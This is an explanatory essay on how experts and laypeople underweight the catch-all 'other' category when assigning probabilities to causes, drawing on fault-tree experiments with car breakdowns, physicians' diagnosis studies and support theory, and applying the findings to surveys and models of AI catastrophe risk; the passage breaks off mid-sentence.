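# How experts underestimate the "other" category when they assign probabilities to AI failure scenarios

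## What a catch-all category is and how errors in it distort a risk breakdown

A catch-all category is the entry in a list of causes that covers everything the other entries leave out. It usually has a label such as "all other problems" or "other scenarios", and some writers call it the residual. Anyone who divides the probability of a failure among its possible causes needs one, because hardly any list for a complicated failure is complete. An engineer might ask what share of pump breakdowns comes from worn seals, power cuts, operator error and anything else. Researchers who study AI risk ask the same sort of question about disasters that have not happened. They ask how likely it is that a catastrophe caused by an AI system would come by each of the routes people have described, and how likely it is that it would come by some other route.

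People tend to give the catch-all too little probability, as psychologists found in a 1978 experiment on cars that fail to start. If experts on AI do the same, their breakdowns of AI risk make the named scenarios look more important than they are and understate the danger from scenarios that have no name yet. The size and even the direction of this distortion depend on the form of the question.

### Fault trees and the branch for everything else

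Analysts usually draw a risk breakdown as a fault tree. They start from one undesired event, called the top event, and work backward to its possible causes. Each cause is a branch, which can split into causes of its own. Logic gates show how the branches combine. An OR gate means that any one of the causes is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them have to occur together.

A fault tree can look complete without including everything that might go wrong. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), written for NASA, cautions that the faults in a tree "are not exhaustive" and cover only those that the analyst considers realistic. The analyst makes this judgement before anyone assigns probabilities, and the tree omits any cause considered unrealistic unless it has a branch for other causes.

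*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an everyday example from the 1978 experiment, a tree whose top event is a car that will not start, delaying the driver's trip by at least a minute. Six branches cover the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief, and a seventh covers "All Other Problems". People who see the tree estimate how many of every 100 such delays come from each branch, and their answers must add up to 100.

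That instruction only makes sense if the seven branches form a partition, meaning that they cover all possible outcomes and do not overlap. A car with a flat battery and an empty tank belongs under two branches, so people need a rule for which one counts as the cause, or the shares will add up to more than 100. Without the seventh branch, people would have to put every unusual breakdown in a branch where it does not belong.

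AI researchers have drawn trees like this too. The top event in Barrett and Baum's (2016) *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. An AND gate just below it requires both that the AI gain a decisive advantage over humanity and that its actions be unsafe. Further down, the tree has three branches for the "seed AI", the first system able to improve itself over and over. It might have a novel design, be an emulation of a whole human brain, or fall under "other seed AI". The novel designs have their own catch-all one level below, and so does one of those designs.

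The part of the tree about human attempts to give the AI safe goals also has a catch-all. Barrett and Baum list four ways an attempt could go wrong (nobody tries, the theory is mistaken, the implementation has an error, an adversary interferes) and a fifth, "other failure". For one of their catch-alls, they say they know of no prominent proposal that would fall into it, though such proposals may exist. They assign no probabilities to any of this because they think many of the quantities are too uncertain. Anyone who wanted numbers would have to estimate the probability of a catch-all at successive levels of the tree, with very little information each time.

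### What should happen when a branch disappears

Pruning a tree means removing branches from the list. This doesn't change how likely the removed branches are, so their probability should move to the catch-all. For example, if someone removes "ignition" from a diagram of car faults, the catch-all should include the probability of ignition faults.

This gives a simple rule of coherence. Suppose the full list has named branches with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, and a catch-all with probability r, and that together they make 1. If the pruned list lacks some of the named branches, then

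new catch-all = r + the sum of the probabilities of the removed branches,

and every branch still on the list keeps the probability it had.

Suppose researchers ask a group of experts to assume that AI has caused a catastrophe, and to divide 100% among four scenarios and "other". They ask a second group, chosen at random from the same pool, the same question without the last two scenarios.

| | Full list | Short list, coherent answer | Short list, answer given |
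|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system escapes human control | 25% | 25% | 36% |
| Terrorists use AI to make a pathogen | 20% | 20% | 29% |
| AI weapons set off a great-power war | 20% | not listed | not listed |
| A dictator uses AI to hold power for good | 15% | not listed | not listed |
| Other | 20% | 55% | 35% |

On the short list, "other" should hold its original 20% plus the 20% and 15% from the two missing scenarios, for a total of 55%. The second group gives it only 35%, so just 15 of the 35 points from the missing scenarios go to "other". The remaining 20 go to the two scenarios still listed, which get a combined 65% instead of 45%, although nobody has learned anything new about either. The table divides that 65% between them in the same ratio as before.

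An error of this size could easily change a decision. Suppose the overall probability of an AI catastrophe is 10%. Applying the short-list answers to that total gives 6.5% for the two named scenarios combined and 3.5% for everything else. The full-list answers give 4.5% and 5.5%, which reverses the order. A funder who uses the short-list numbers would spend most of the money on two scenarios that account for less than half of the danger by the full-list group's estimate.

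The rule tests only whether two sets of answers are consistent with each other. If they aren't, at least one set is wrong, but the rule can't identify which. The 20% that the first group gave to "other" might also be too low, since those experts also worked from a list and may have neglected a fifth scenario for the same reason that the second group neglected the third and fourth.

The second group's answers are a poor guide to the risk because the survey left some scenarios out only by design, not because they were minor. The answers would be more understandable if respondents assumed that the survey's writers had listed the main scenarios, which would be a sensible reason to give those more weight. Some respondents may well think this way.

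### Three formats, and the error each one produces

The example above asks people to divide a fixed 100% among scenarios, as did a 2020 survey of AI researchers that listed "other" as the last option. Because the total is fixed, any probability that people fail to give to "other" goes to the named scenarios and makes their shares too large. The breakdown doesn't measure how likely a catastrophe is in the first place.

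Risk models often work the other way round. The modeller estimates the probability of each path to harm and then combines the paths into a total. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, do this for AI-enabled cyberattacks, at the organisation SaferAI. When a scenario has several alternative paths, and the success of one does not affect the others, they calculate the chance that at least one succeeds as

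P = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − Pₖ).

Multiplying the chances that each path fails gives the chance that they all fail, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one leads to the harm. For three paths with a probability of 10% each, the result is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. The simple sum, 30%, is slightly higher because it counts the harm twice when two paths would both have succeeded.

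This formula has no "other" category. Modellers can add one as a leak term, the probability that failure comes by a path the model does not contain. In a footnote, Murray and colleagues acknowledge the term's importance and say they do not claim to have included every path, but they leave it out for simplicity. Arithmetically, that is the same as giving the catch-all exactly 0%. If the three paths above had a leak of 10% beside them, the total would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34.4%, so leaving out the leak makes the total about seven percentage points too low without changing the probabilities of the listed paths.

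Slovic and colleagues report that critics of nuclear safety studies in the 1970s feared that analysts would overlook important pathways to an accident and so underestimate the risk. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draw a similar conclusion from a workshop with 22 experts, that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on risk. A lower bound is still useful for comparing safety measures, but much less useful to a regulator who wants to know whether a system stays below a limit and therefore needs to know how high the risk could be.

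The total is a lower bound only if the numbers for the listed paths are sound. The formula also gives too high a total when paths tend to succeed together. For example, two paths at 10% that always succeed or fail as a pair have a combined probability of 10%, but the formula gives 19%. Leaving out an alternative path, which would sit under an OR gate, makes the total too low, but leaving out a required step makes it too high. If an attack needs three steps, each with a 50% chance, and the modeller forgets one, the model gives 25% when the true figure is 12.5%.

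In the remaining format, people rate each risk separately and somebody adds up the results, so the total can come out too high. If six AI risks are each rated at 20%, the ratings add up to 120%, which is impossible for a probability. If the six were independent, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 74%. Overlap between categories can raise the total further above the true probability. Jackson and colleagues point out that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of potential and observed risks, contains many overlapping entries. Adding a rating for "AI-assisted cyberattacks" to one for "attacks on infrastructure" counts a hacked power grid twice.

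Respondents who rate each risk separately don't have to trade one off against another, so they can rate each one generously without noticing what the ratings add up to. The sum also leaves out unlisted causes, just as a model without a leak term does, which lowers the total. Which error is larger varies from list to list, so the total is only sometimes too high.

A finding about one format therefore does not carry over to another. If a published total for AI risk comes from a model built from listed paths, it is reasonable to suspect that neglect of "other" has made it too low. In a survey where experts divided 100% among categories, the neglect distorts the shares but is not evidence about the total.

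### Causes left off the list and causes nobody has thought of

A catch-all category covers two kinds of cause. Omitted causes are known to somebody but left out, perhaps to keep the list from getting too long. Murray and colleagues had 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack in their cyber example, and kept only the ones that seemed most relevant. Other causes are unimagined. A driver in 1978 could have named the ignition system whether or not the diagram showed it, but would hardly have named a key with an electronic chip that the car fails to recognise, because ordinary cars had no such keys.

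The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distinguishes between known and unknown omissions in its guidance on uncertainty in reactor risk assessments. If analysts know that something is missing from a model, they can extend the model to include it, or make a deliberately pessimistic estimate to show that the missing piece would add little risk. The NRC says that failure modes nobody knows about "cannot be addressed analytically". For those, it relies on several layers of defence, safety margins, and monitoring of how the plant performs.

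Whether a cause is unknown depends on who is asked, since one that a survey respondent has never considered may be routine to a specialist. But unknown causes probably make up a larger share of the catch-all for AI than for cars. Mechanics have seen many cars that would not start, so little in their catch-all is likely to be new to the trade. According to Jackson and colleagues, general-purpose AI can fail in ways that are novel and hard to enumerate, and they find no historical analogues for loss of control that a list could be based on.

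Experiments can directly test only whether people neglect known causes that were omitted from a list. A researcher removes a branch to which another group has already assigned a probability, and that probability is how much "other" should have gained. This cannot be done for an unimagined cause, because the researcher would have to think of it before any group could assign it a probability. People who overlook causes they could have named may do even worse with causes they could not, but this is an inference. It could be wrong for a careful forecaster who sets aside a fixed allowance for surprises before looking at the list.

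## Experiments with pruned lists: students, mechanics and physicians

In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people allow for causes missing from a fault tree for a car that will not start. In their paper, reprinted in a later collection as *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), they note that fault trees come in many formats, some deliberate and some accidental. The experiment tested how much the format alone changes people's estimates.

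When a fault tree was missing branches, students gave "other" about a third of the share that the full tree implied, and experienced mechanics gave it about half. In a 1995 experiment, doctors who worked from a shortened list of diagnoses gave "other" nearly three-quarters of the share that the full list implied.

### The car tree with branches missing

On the full tree, each of the six named branches had a column of smaller causes beneath it, but "All Other Problems" had nothing under it. The battery branch, for example, listed corroded terminals, cold weather and lights left on. The starting system branch included the seat belts of 1974 cars, which could keep the engine from starting if the driver had not fastened them.

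The instructions described the chart as an aid to thinking about the problem. They said that it showed six "major deficiencies" and had a last category because these "probably don't cover all possibilities". So the students didn't have to work out for themselves that the list was incomplete.

One group of students saw this full tree. A second group saw a tree without the starting system, the ignition system or mischief (the "no-ignition tree"). A third saw a tree without the battery, the fuel system or other engine problems (the "no-battery tree"). The instructions for these two groups were the same except that they mentioned three major deficiencies instead of six. Fischhoff and his colleagues later repeated part of the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The table gives the average shares that Slovic and colleagues report, rounded to whole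 percentages, so some columns' totals are one percentage point off 100%.

| | Students, full tree | Students, no-ignition tree | Students, no-battery tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, no-ignition tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | – | 41% | 48% |
| Starting system | 20% | – | 36% | 11% | – |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | – | 10% | 23% |
| Ignition system | 14% | – | 34% | 25% | – |
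| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% | – | 5% | 7% |
| Mischief | 5% | – | 7% | 3% | – |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% | 6% | 22% |
| Coherent share for "all other problems" | – | 47% | 61% | – | 44% |
| Number of people | 93 | 29 | 26 | 13 | 16 |

On the no-ignition tree, "all other problems" should have risen from 8% to 47%, because students who saw the three missing branches gave them a total of 39 percentage points. It rose only to 14%. On the no-battery tree, it should have reached 61% but reached only 23%. The full-tree group considered the battery the most common cause, and almost any driver has heard of battery failure, yet most of the battery's share still went to the remaining branches.

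In the no-ignition tree, all three remaining branches grew by between a half and two-thirds, so they kept their order and roughly their proportions. Someone who saw only those answers would have had no reason to suspect them. Growth was less even in the no-battery tree, where ignition more than doubled, from 14% to 34%, while mischief rose from 5% to 7%. An analyst who tried to correct the error by scaling all the named branches down by the same factor would get close to the full-tree answers for the no-ignition tree but not for the no-battery tree.

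In a second study, which replicated the first, people also judged how likely a car was to fail to start from any cause. Those who saw pruned trees judged it less likely than those who saw the full tree. Slovic and colleagues report the direction of this difference but not its size, so it can't support a numerical correction. It does suggest that a short list can lead people to underestimate a danger as well as misjudge where it comes from. Slovic and colleagues also report that removing large sections of the tree had little effect on how complete people thought it was.

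### Adding detail and splitting a branch

Fischhoff and his colleagues varied two other features of the tree. The *Advanced Decision Technology Program Annual Progress Report* (1977), which Decisions and Designs wrote for the US defence agency that funded the research, summarises the results. Adding more detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches had relatively little effect. Presenting one branch as two made it seem more important.

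Suppose an analyst splits the "ignition system" branch into two, one for the spark plugs and one for the rest of the ignition. Together, the two branches cover the same faults as the original. If people behave as they did in the experiment, they will give the two branches a larger total share than they would have given the single branch, even though they have no new information about cars. This effect, in which people judge a whole less probable than the sum of its parts, is called subadditivity.

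The two results are a little hard to reconcile. Splitting a branch raises its share, but listing more ignition faults mostly didn't raise the ignition system's share, even though a longer list also reminds people of more ways for the ignition to fail. The explanation may be the number of branches to which people assign probabilities. If so, a survey on AI could describe cyberattacks and engineered pathogens at length under the single heading of "misuse" without inflating their combined share much, but giving each its own line would be more likely to inflate it.

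Pruning reverses splitting by merging several branches that each had their own line into a line that already existed. If splitting a cause in two raises its share, then merging three causes into "all other problems" should lower theirs, and the table shows a large drop.

### Doctors and incomplete lists of diagnoses

Doctors also divide probability among possible causes when they make a diagnosis, and a doctor who forgets the unlisted causes may treat the wrong disease. *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) reports four experiments that tested support theory on doctors and medical students. Tversky and Koehler had proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities.

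The first experiment is the closest to the car study. Fifty-nine house officers (doctors still in hospital training) at Stanford University read about a 22-year-old actress who had had pain in the lower right of her abdomen for 12 hours and whose last period was four weeks earlier. Half of them, selected at random, gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half gave probabilities for the same three options plus appendicitis, pyelonephritis (a kidney infection) and pelvic inflammatory disease. All the doctors knew that the patient had only one condition and that their probabilities should add up to 100%.

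On the short list, "none of the above" got 50%. On the long list, the same set of possibilities (the three extra diagnoses plus what was left of "none of the above") got 69%. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 200 tries if the list made no difference. Gastroenteritis got 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one, which leaves about 19% and 15% for ectopic pregnancy. Gastroenteritis therefore got about 15 of the 19 points that the unlisted diagnoses lost. One named cause also got much more than an even share in the no-battery tree.

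Redelmeier and colleagues suggest that the long list either reminded doctors of diseases they had overlooked or drew their attention to diseases they already had in mind. Probably few Stanford doctors had forgotten appendicitis, since pain in the lower right of the abdomen is its textbook symptom. The second explanation therefore seems better, at least for that diagnosis.

The second experiment had no list at all. Fifty-two experienced physicians at Tel Aviv University read about a 67-year-old retired farmer in hospital with a heart attack and no sign of complications. Each physician gave the probability of just one outcome, assigned at random. The averages were:

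- 14% for dying during this hospital stay
- 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year
- 55% for living more than one year but less than ten
- 69% for living more than ten years

Exactly one of these four outcomes has to happen, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. They added up to 164% (95% confidence interval 134% to 194%). Each physician had in effect weighed one named outcome against an unnamed remainder, and gave the remainder too little probability. Forgetting the alternatives probably isn't the reason, because anyone who thinks about a patient living more than ten years knows that the patient might die sooner.

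The effect disappeared when there were only two possible outcomes, because naming one also makes the other plain. Redelmeier and colleagues had 149 final-year medical students in Toronto read about the same farmer. Half gave the probability that he would survive his stay in hospital, and the other half gave the probability that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, for a total of 99%. If people simply exaggerated the probability of whatever they were asked to evaluate, both numbers would have been too high and the total would have been well over 100%.

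The students in Toronto put survival at 78%, while the Tel Aviv physicians, who judged survival in three separate parts, gave those parts a combined 150%. The two groups may have different views about heart attacks, but no difference in medical opinion can explain why the parts add up to more than 100%.

In the last experiment, another 148 final-year students in Toronto read about a 43-year-old journalist with lupus (a disease of the immune system), a fever, a headache and tender sinuses, and recommended what to do. One version of the case ended by saying that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The other ended with five examples of possible diagnoses, including sinusitis, an infection inside the skull and bleeding around the brain. Among the students who read the five examples, 32% recommended a CT scan of the head, compared with 20% of those who read only about sinusitis.

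This is the weakest of the four results. With about 74 students in each half, the gap is about nine people. Redelmeier and colleagues report it as significant at the 5% level, but the rounded percentages reach that level only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Students could also have taken the mention of bleeding around the brain as a hint that somebody senior was worried about it. The result is still useful because, if it holds, leaving causes off a list can change which precautions people take against them, as well as the probabilities they assign.

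Redelmeier and colleagues know of no simple way to eliminate the effect. They advise clinicians to break up broad categories and compare possibilities at similar levels of detail, so that they don't weigh one specific diagnosis against a vague remainder.

### How much knowledge helps

Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were "almost as insensitive" to missing branches as the students, but their figures can be read more favorably to the mechanics. On the no-ignition tree, the mechanics moved about two-fifths of the missing share into "all other problems", while the students moved about a sixth. The mechanics' figure was still 22 or 23 points too low, compared with 33 points for the students. With only 13 mechanics on one tree and 16 on the other, chance could explain some of both their advantage over the students and their shortfall.

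*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (Ofir, 2000) compared people who knew more about a fault tree's subject with people who knew less. The more knowledgeable group was more accurate and less biased, but, as in earlier studies, even this group failed to move the full share of the missing branches into "all other problems".

Ofir's further experiments suggest that knowledge also changes how people arrive at their answer. In one, some people had to come up with a few reasons for the failure and others had to come up with more. Those who produced more reasons gave the catch-all a smaller share, even though they had just filled it with examples. Producing many reasons felt difficult, and they apparently took the difficulty as a sign that such problems were uncommon. In two more experiments, this feeling of ease or difficulty swayed people who knew relatively little about the subject,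 while those who knew more relied on the reasons they had recalled.

The medical experiments don't show how much expertise helps, because Redelmeier and colleagues did not give the same cases to people without medical training. They do show that trained doctors can still underestimate the "other" category. The house officers did better than the mechanics, giving "none of the above" 72% of the probability that the long list implied, compared with the mechanics' 49%. But the tasks were too different for a fair comparison, because the doctors were considering one patient with a fairly distinctive pain and the mechanics were considering every car in the country.

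So knowledge probably shrinks the effect without removing it. This is only modestly reassuring about AI experts, who lack the mechanics' long record of past failures. Many scenarios on a typical list also involve biology, warfare or politics, where an AI researcher may be more like Ofir's less knowledgeable group. This argument relies on analogy, and it would be better to test AI experts directly.

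### What a comparison between two lists can establish

Slovic and colleagues base their claim that "other" should have been 47% on other students' answers to the full tree, not on a count of real breakdowns. If only 20% of real delays came from causes missing from the no-ignition tree, the pruned-tree answer of 14% would be closer to the truth than 47%, and the error would be mainly in the full tree, which made minor causes look important. The actress's case has no correct diagnosis to check against either, because she is invented.

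The mechanics disagreed with the students about individual causes, putting the battery at 41% where the students put it at 26%, and the starting system at 11% instead of 20%. But they agreed almost exactly on how much the pruned trees left out. Based on the mechanics' full-tree answers, "all other problems" should get 44% on the no-ignition tree and 62% on the no-battery tree. Based on the students' answers, the figures are 47% and 61%. By either standard, the students who saw the pruned trees gave "all other problems" far too little. However, both groups worked from the same full tree, so if it inflated estimates for the smaller branches, it could have done so for both.

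A full list does not guarantee accurate estimates. In another study that Slovic and colleagues describe, people were given an unpruned list of 41 causes of death and estimated how many Americans died from each every year. The researchers could compare the answers with public health statistics. People judged that accidents killed about as many Americans as diseases did, but diseases killed about 15 times as many.

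The heart attack experiment comes closest to testing estimates against real outcomes. Redelmeier and colleagues compared the physicians' estimates with frequencies in the medical literature, and all four averages were too high. The invented farmer may not match the average patient in published records, so the size of each error is uncertain. But a total of 164% is impossible for any patient, and the comparison suggests that the excess was spread over all four outcomes. The physicians therefore gave the unnamed alternatives too little probability, not just less than another group gave them.

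The students with pruned trees may also have had good reason to trust the list, since the instructions called its three branches "major deficiencies". Redelmeier and colleagues consider a similar objection, that asking about one possibility hints that it is a serious one. They accept that such hints may contribute to the effect, but doubt that they explain all of it. Hints should have made the students' figures for surviving and dying add up to more than 100%, and they didn't. The Tel Aviv physicians also knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, so they had little reason to take the choice of their own outcome as a hint. In experiments outside medicine, the effect persisted even when people knew that the possibility they were judging had been picked at random.

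Those replies work well for questions about a single outcome but less well for lists. Neither the students with the pruned trees nor the house officers with the short list had been given a reason to think the selection was arbitrary, and some may have trusted it. That explanation is more plausible for causes people know little about than for flat batteries, since few drivers would assume they are rare just because a diagram left them out.

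The students on the no-ignition tree moved, on average, about a sixth of the missing share into "all other problems". Every student could have moved about a sixth, or one student in six could have moved all of it while the rest moved none. In the first case, a researcher could apply a rough correction to everyone's answers. In the second, it would make more sense to find out what the one student in six was doing.

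The branches that Fischhoff and his colleagues removed were large, accounting for 39% of all delays in one case and 53% in the other, by the students' full-tree answers. A list that omits only a few rare causes can't produce errors of 33 or 38 points, because those causes don't have that much probability between them. Nobody knows how much probability is missing from a list of AI catastrophes, so the proportion of it that people fail to move to "other" is more useful than the number of points. But that proportion also varied a good deal, even with the same car and instructions: 84% for students on the no-ignition tree, 72% for students on the no-battery tree, and 59% for the mechanics.

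## Why unlisted causes lose weight: memory, unclear categories and support theory

When a tree has no ignition branch, a person can assign too little probability to "all other problems" for several reasons. They might not think of ignition faults. They might think of them but count them under "battery", since both are electrical. Or they might assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important. A reminder helps someone who forgot the ignition, and a clearer label helps someone who put it under the wrong heading, but neither does much for someone who trusts the list.

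Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations and found that memory and unclear categories contribute to the error, but trust in the list does not. Support theory, which Tversky and Koehler published the same year, gives a way to measure the loss. By that measure, unlisted causes lost between 55% and 82% of their weight in the experiments on cars and diagnoses.

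### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

Russo and Kolzow call the three explanations availability (how easily something comes to mind), ambiguity and credibility. Any of the three could produce the same low figure for "all other problems", so Russo and Kolzow needed a separate way to observe each one.

To test credibility, they varied how believable the cover story was. If people underestimate the catch-all because they trust the tree, those given a less believable story should assign more probability to missing causes. To isolate availability, they observed people generating causes of the fault separately from estimating probabilities. People probably also overlook a cause when estimating if they seldom generate it. To assess ambiguity, they observed how people sorted causes into categories. Sorting supplied causes doesn't require recall, so disagreement about where they belong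 can't come from forgetting.

Russo and Kolzow concluded that biased availability is a "broad threat to the validity of likelihood estimates". Ambiguity in the causes or categories added to the problem whenever the tree's designers could not remove it. Participants had clear expectations about what a credible fault tree should contain, but Russo and Kolzow could not attribute any of the underestimation of the catch-all category to the tree's credibility.

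The credibility result is helpful because the students in the 1978 car experiment had some reason to trust their trees. It would be less convincing if people had no views about what makes a tree credible, because they might then have ignored the cover story. But this was only one experiment, and a survey of AI risks written by well-known researchers may have more authority than a psychologist's cover story. Respondents also have no experience of AI catastrophes to check the list against.

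The rule for judging people's answers is that a removed branch's probability should move to the catch-all. This assumes that the remaining labels keep their meanings, but ambiguous labels may not. Someone who sees both branches may put a loose wire between the battery and the ignition switch under "ignition system", while someone who sees only the "battery" branch may put it under "battery". If enough people do this, part of the rise in the battery branch's probability when the ignition branch is removed comes from a broader idea of what counts as a battery fault. Those people have considered the wire, but an analyst who reads the label narrowly will still misunderstand their answers.

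Categories of AI risk are less clearly separated than car parts. Suppose a survey lists "an AI system escapes human control" but not "AI weapons set off a great-power war". A respondent who imagines an autonomous weapon that fires without orders and starts a war could reasonably count it as loss of control. A funder would then see a large figure for loss of control without knowing that it included weapons scenarios. Defining each category, with a rule for borderline cases, should reduce this part of the error, but it won't help respondents who never thought of the weapon.

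People can know about a possibility and still give it little weight because it isn't in the question, so forgetting can't be the full explanation either. Redelmeier and colleagues attribute the Tel Aviv physicians' total of 164% for the heart attack patient to attention rather than memory.

### How support theory works

Support theory covers both memory and attention. Tversky and Koehler call a description of an event a "hypothesis". The support for a hypothesis A, written s(A), is how strong a person thinks the evidence for it is. *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997) explains that support can come from data, such as the homicide rate in a population, or from an impression, such as how closely a student matches the stereotype of an engineer.

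When exactly one of two hypotheses must be true, the judged probability of A is its share of the total support:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If A has support of 3 and B has support of 1, A gets 75% and B gets 25%. Only the ratio matters, so supports of 30 and 10 would give the same probabilities. The two probabilities always add up to 100%, which fits the estimates of the medical students in Toronto, whose average probabilities for surviving and dying added up to 99%.

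The theory departs from ordinary probability when one description covers several possibilities. "Homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" refer to the same deaths, but the longer description names the parts. A description that leaves its parts unnamed is packed, and naming them is unpacking. Support theory assumes that

s(homicide) ≤ s(homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger) ≤ s(homicide by an acquaintance) + s(homicide by a stranger).

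The inequality on the left means that naming the parts raises support or leaves it unchanged. The one on the right means that people give the parts at least as much total support when they evaluate them separately as when they evaluate them together. Redelmeier and colleagues compare this to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the map gets more detailed.

The two inequalities help explain why splitting a branch of the car tree raised its share, while adding detail beneath it had little effect. Adding detail corresponds roughly to the left inequality, and splitting corresponds to both together. The results fit the theory if most of the increase comes from the right inequality, where each part gets its own estimate.

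A catch-all is a packed description of everything off the list. Suppose that A, B, C and D are the only possibilities, and someone judges A against "anything else". Koehler and colleagues write the support for "anything else" as

s(not A) = w × (s(B) + s(C) + s(D)),

where w is a discount between 0 and 1. If w is 1, packing costs the alternatives nothing. If w is 0.5, they count for half of what they would count for separately.

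For example, if all four possibilities have a support of 1 and w is 0.5, the judged probability of A is 1 / (1 + 0.5 × 3), or 40%, when it should be 25%. B, C and D also get 40% when each is judged in turn, so the four judgments add up to 160%. The excess comes entirely from packing the other three possibilities together each time, not from exaggerating the evidence for any of them.

Brenner and Koehler (1999) point out in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* that when people compare one specific possibility with another, the two probabilities they give typically add up to 100%. The inflation appears when people compare a specific possibility with several others grouped together.

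### Estimating the discount

The experiment on the actress with abdominal pain gives a rough value for w. On the short list, doctors gave "none of the above" 50% and the two named diagnoses a combined 50%, so the odds were 50 to 50, or 1. On the long list, the same unlisted possibilities got 69% against 31% for the two named diagnoses, which is odds of about 2.23. If the two diagnoses had the same support in both groups, then

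w = (50/50) / (69/31) ≈ 0.45.

On this estimate, packing the other diagnoses into a catch-all cut their weight by more than half. Dividing 50% by 69% gives 0.72, which understates the loss because both percentages are shares of a total that includes the catch-all. When the catch-all loses support, the total shrinks too. Odds avoid this problem by comparing the catch-all only with the named causes.

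The same calculation works for the car trees.

| People and list | Odds of catch-all to named causes, short list | Odds implied by full list | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no-ignition tree | 14 to 86 | 47 to 53 | 0.18 |
| Students, no-battery tree | 23 to 77 | 61 to 39 | 0.19 |
| Mechanics, no-ignition tree | 22 to 78 | 44 to 56 | 0.36 |
| House officers, short list of diagnoses | 50 to 50 | 69 to 31 | 0.45 |

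The two figures for students are almost identical, although the students failed to move 84% of the missing share on one tree and 72% on the other. Much of that difference may be arithmetic, because a constant discount removes a different number of percentage points depending on how much the catch-all should have. With w at 0.45, a catch-all that should get 10% gets about 5%, one that should get 50% gets 31%, and one that should get 90% gets 80%. So w seems better to apply from one list to another than a number of points or a proportion of the missing share.

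The agreement could be luck, since only 29 students saw one tree and 26 the other. Both trees also had four lines, so the tendency toward equal shares may have affected them similarly. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) finds that availability and ambiguity cannot fully explain this tendency.

The heart attack experiment provides a check on the doctors' figure, because it involved different physicians and no list. If w was the same for all four outcomes and their support totals 1, a physician judging an outcome with support s should give odds of s to w × (1 − s). The supports that match the physicians' four average estimates add up to 1 only if w is about 0.41, which is close to the doctors' 0.45. This value is too imprecise to show close agreement, though. The 95% confidence interval for the total of the four estimates ran from 134% to 194%, which would correspond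 to values of w from about 0.66 down to 0.35 if the outcomes were equally likely.

The 0.45 figure is approximate for other reasons as well. The formula compares two hypotheses, but the house officers divided 100% among three or six. The figure also comes from group averages, so we can't tell whether every doctor discounted the unlisted diagnoses by about half or whether some ignored them and others gave them full weight. A different group of doctors saw each list, which adds some noise.

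The assumption that the named diagnoses had the same support in both groups also seems wrong, because it implies that the ratio of gastroenteritis to ectopic pregnancy would be the same in both. The ratio was about 31 to 19 with the short list and 16 to 15 with the long one. Comparing "none of the above" only with gastroenteritis gives a w of 0.37, and comparing it only with ectopic pregnancy gives 0.57.

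Another problem is that the long list also ended with "none of the above", and the doctors presumably gave too little weight to the diagnoses this covered. If so, 69% is too low, and the true w is below 0.45. The same applies to the car trees, because even the full tree had a catch-all.

### Strong evidence for one scenario weakens the rest

Nothing in support theory requires w to be the same for every question. Koehler and colleagues suspected that people discount the alternatives more heavily when the named possibility has strong evidence behind it. Someone with a convincing suspect has little reason to go through the others one by one. In its simplest form, their proposal is

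w = 1 − β × s(A),

where β is a positive number that sets how fast the discount deepens.

They tested this by asking 115 students and staff at Stanford to judge a college student's major from one course the student had taken. The major was always economics, political science, psychology or sociology. Many social science students take statistics and Western civilization, but not many take French literature or modern physics. A separate group of 46 students rated, from 0 to 10, how closely each course related to each major. Statistics scored between 6.2 and 8.7 for the four majors, while French literature scored between 1.7 and 3.5.

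Each participant judged all 16 combinations of course and major, in a mixed order and with a different student's name each time, so that they would not feel obliged to make the answers for a course add up to 100%. Only 7 of the 115 participants had a total of 100% or less. Statistics and Western civilization had higher totals than the other two courses, even though they suit all four majors about equally and so do little to distinguish between them.

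A constant w can't explain that difference. If evidence doubles the support for all four majors, the doubling cancels out and every probability stays the same. If w falls as support rises, the doubling doesn't cancel, and each probability rises. Suppose β is 0.1. When each major has support of 2, w is 0.8 and each gets 29%, for a total of 118%. When each has support of 5, w is 0.5 and each gets 40%, for a total of 160%.

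Brenner and Koehler recount that Koehler and colleagues found the same pattern with a fictional murder. People judged the probability that each of five suspects was guilty. When they got more information that made every suspect look guiltier, the five probabilities added up to more than before, although the story still had only one murderer.

Something similar could happen with AI scenarios. Experts who read a detailed report on engineered pathogens and another on autonomous weapons could come to see both as likely routes to catastrophe. If they estimate the probability of each route separately, both estimates could rise without any other falling. But if they have to divide 100% among all the scenarios, another estimate must fall, and the "other" category is an obvious candidate because nobody writes detailed reports about unnamed scenarios. Some of that fall may be justified, since evidence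 for a named scenario is a reason to give it a larger share. It is a mistake when experts raise a scenario's share just because they have read more about it, without learning that it is more likely than the rest.

Brenner and Koehler went on to ask which of the packed alternatives lose the most. They gave each one its own weight, so that the support for "not A" becomes

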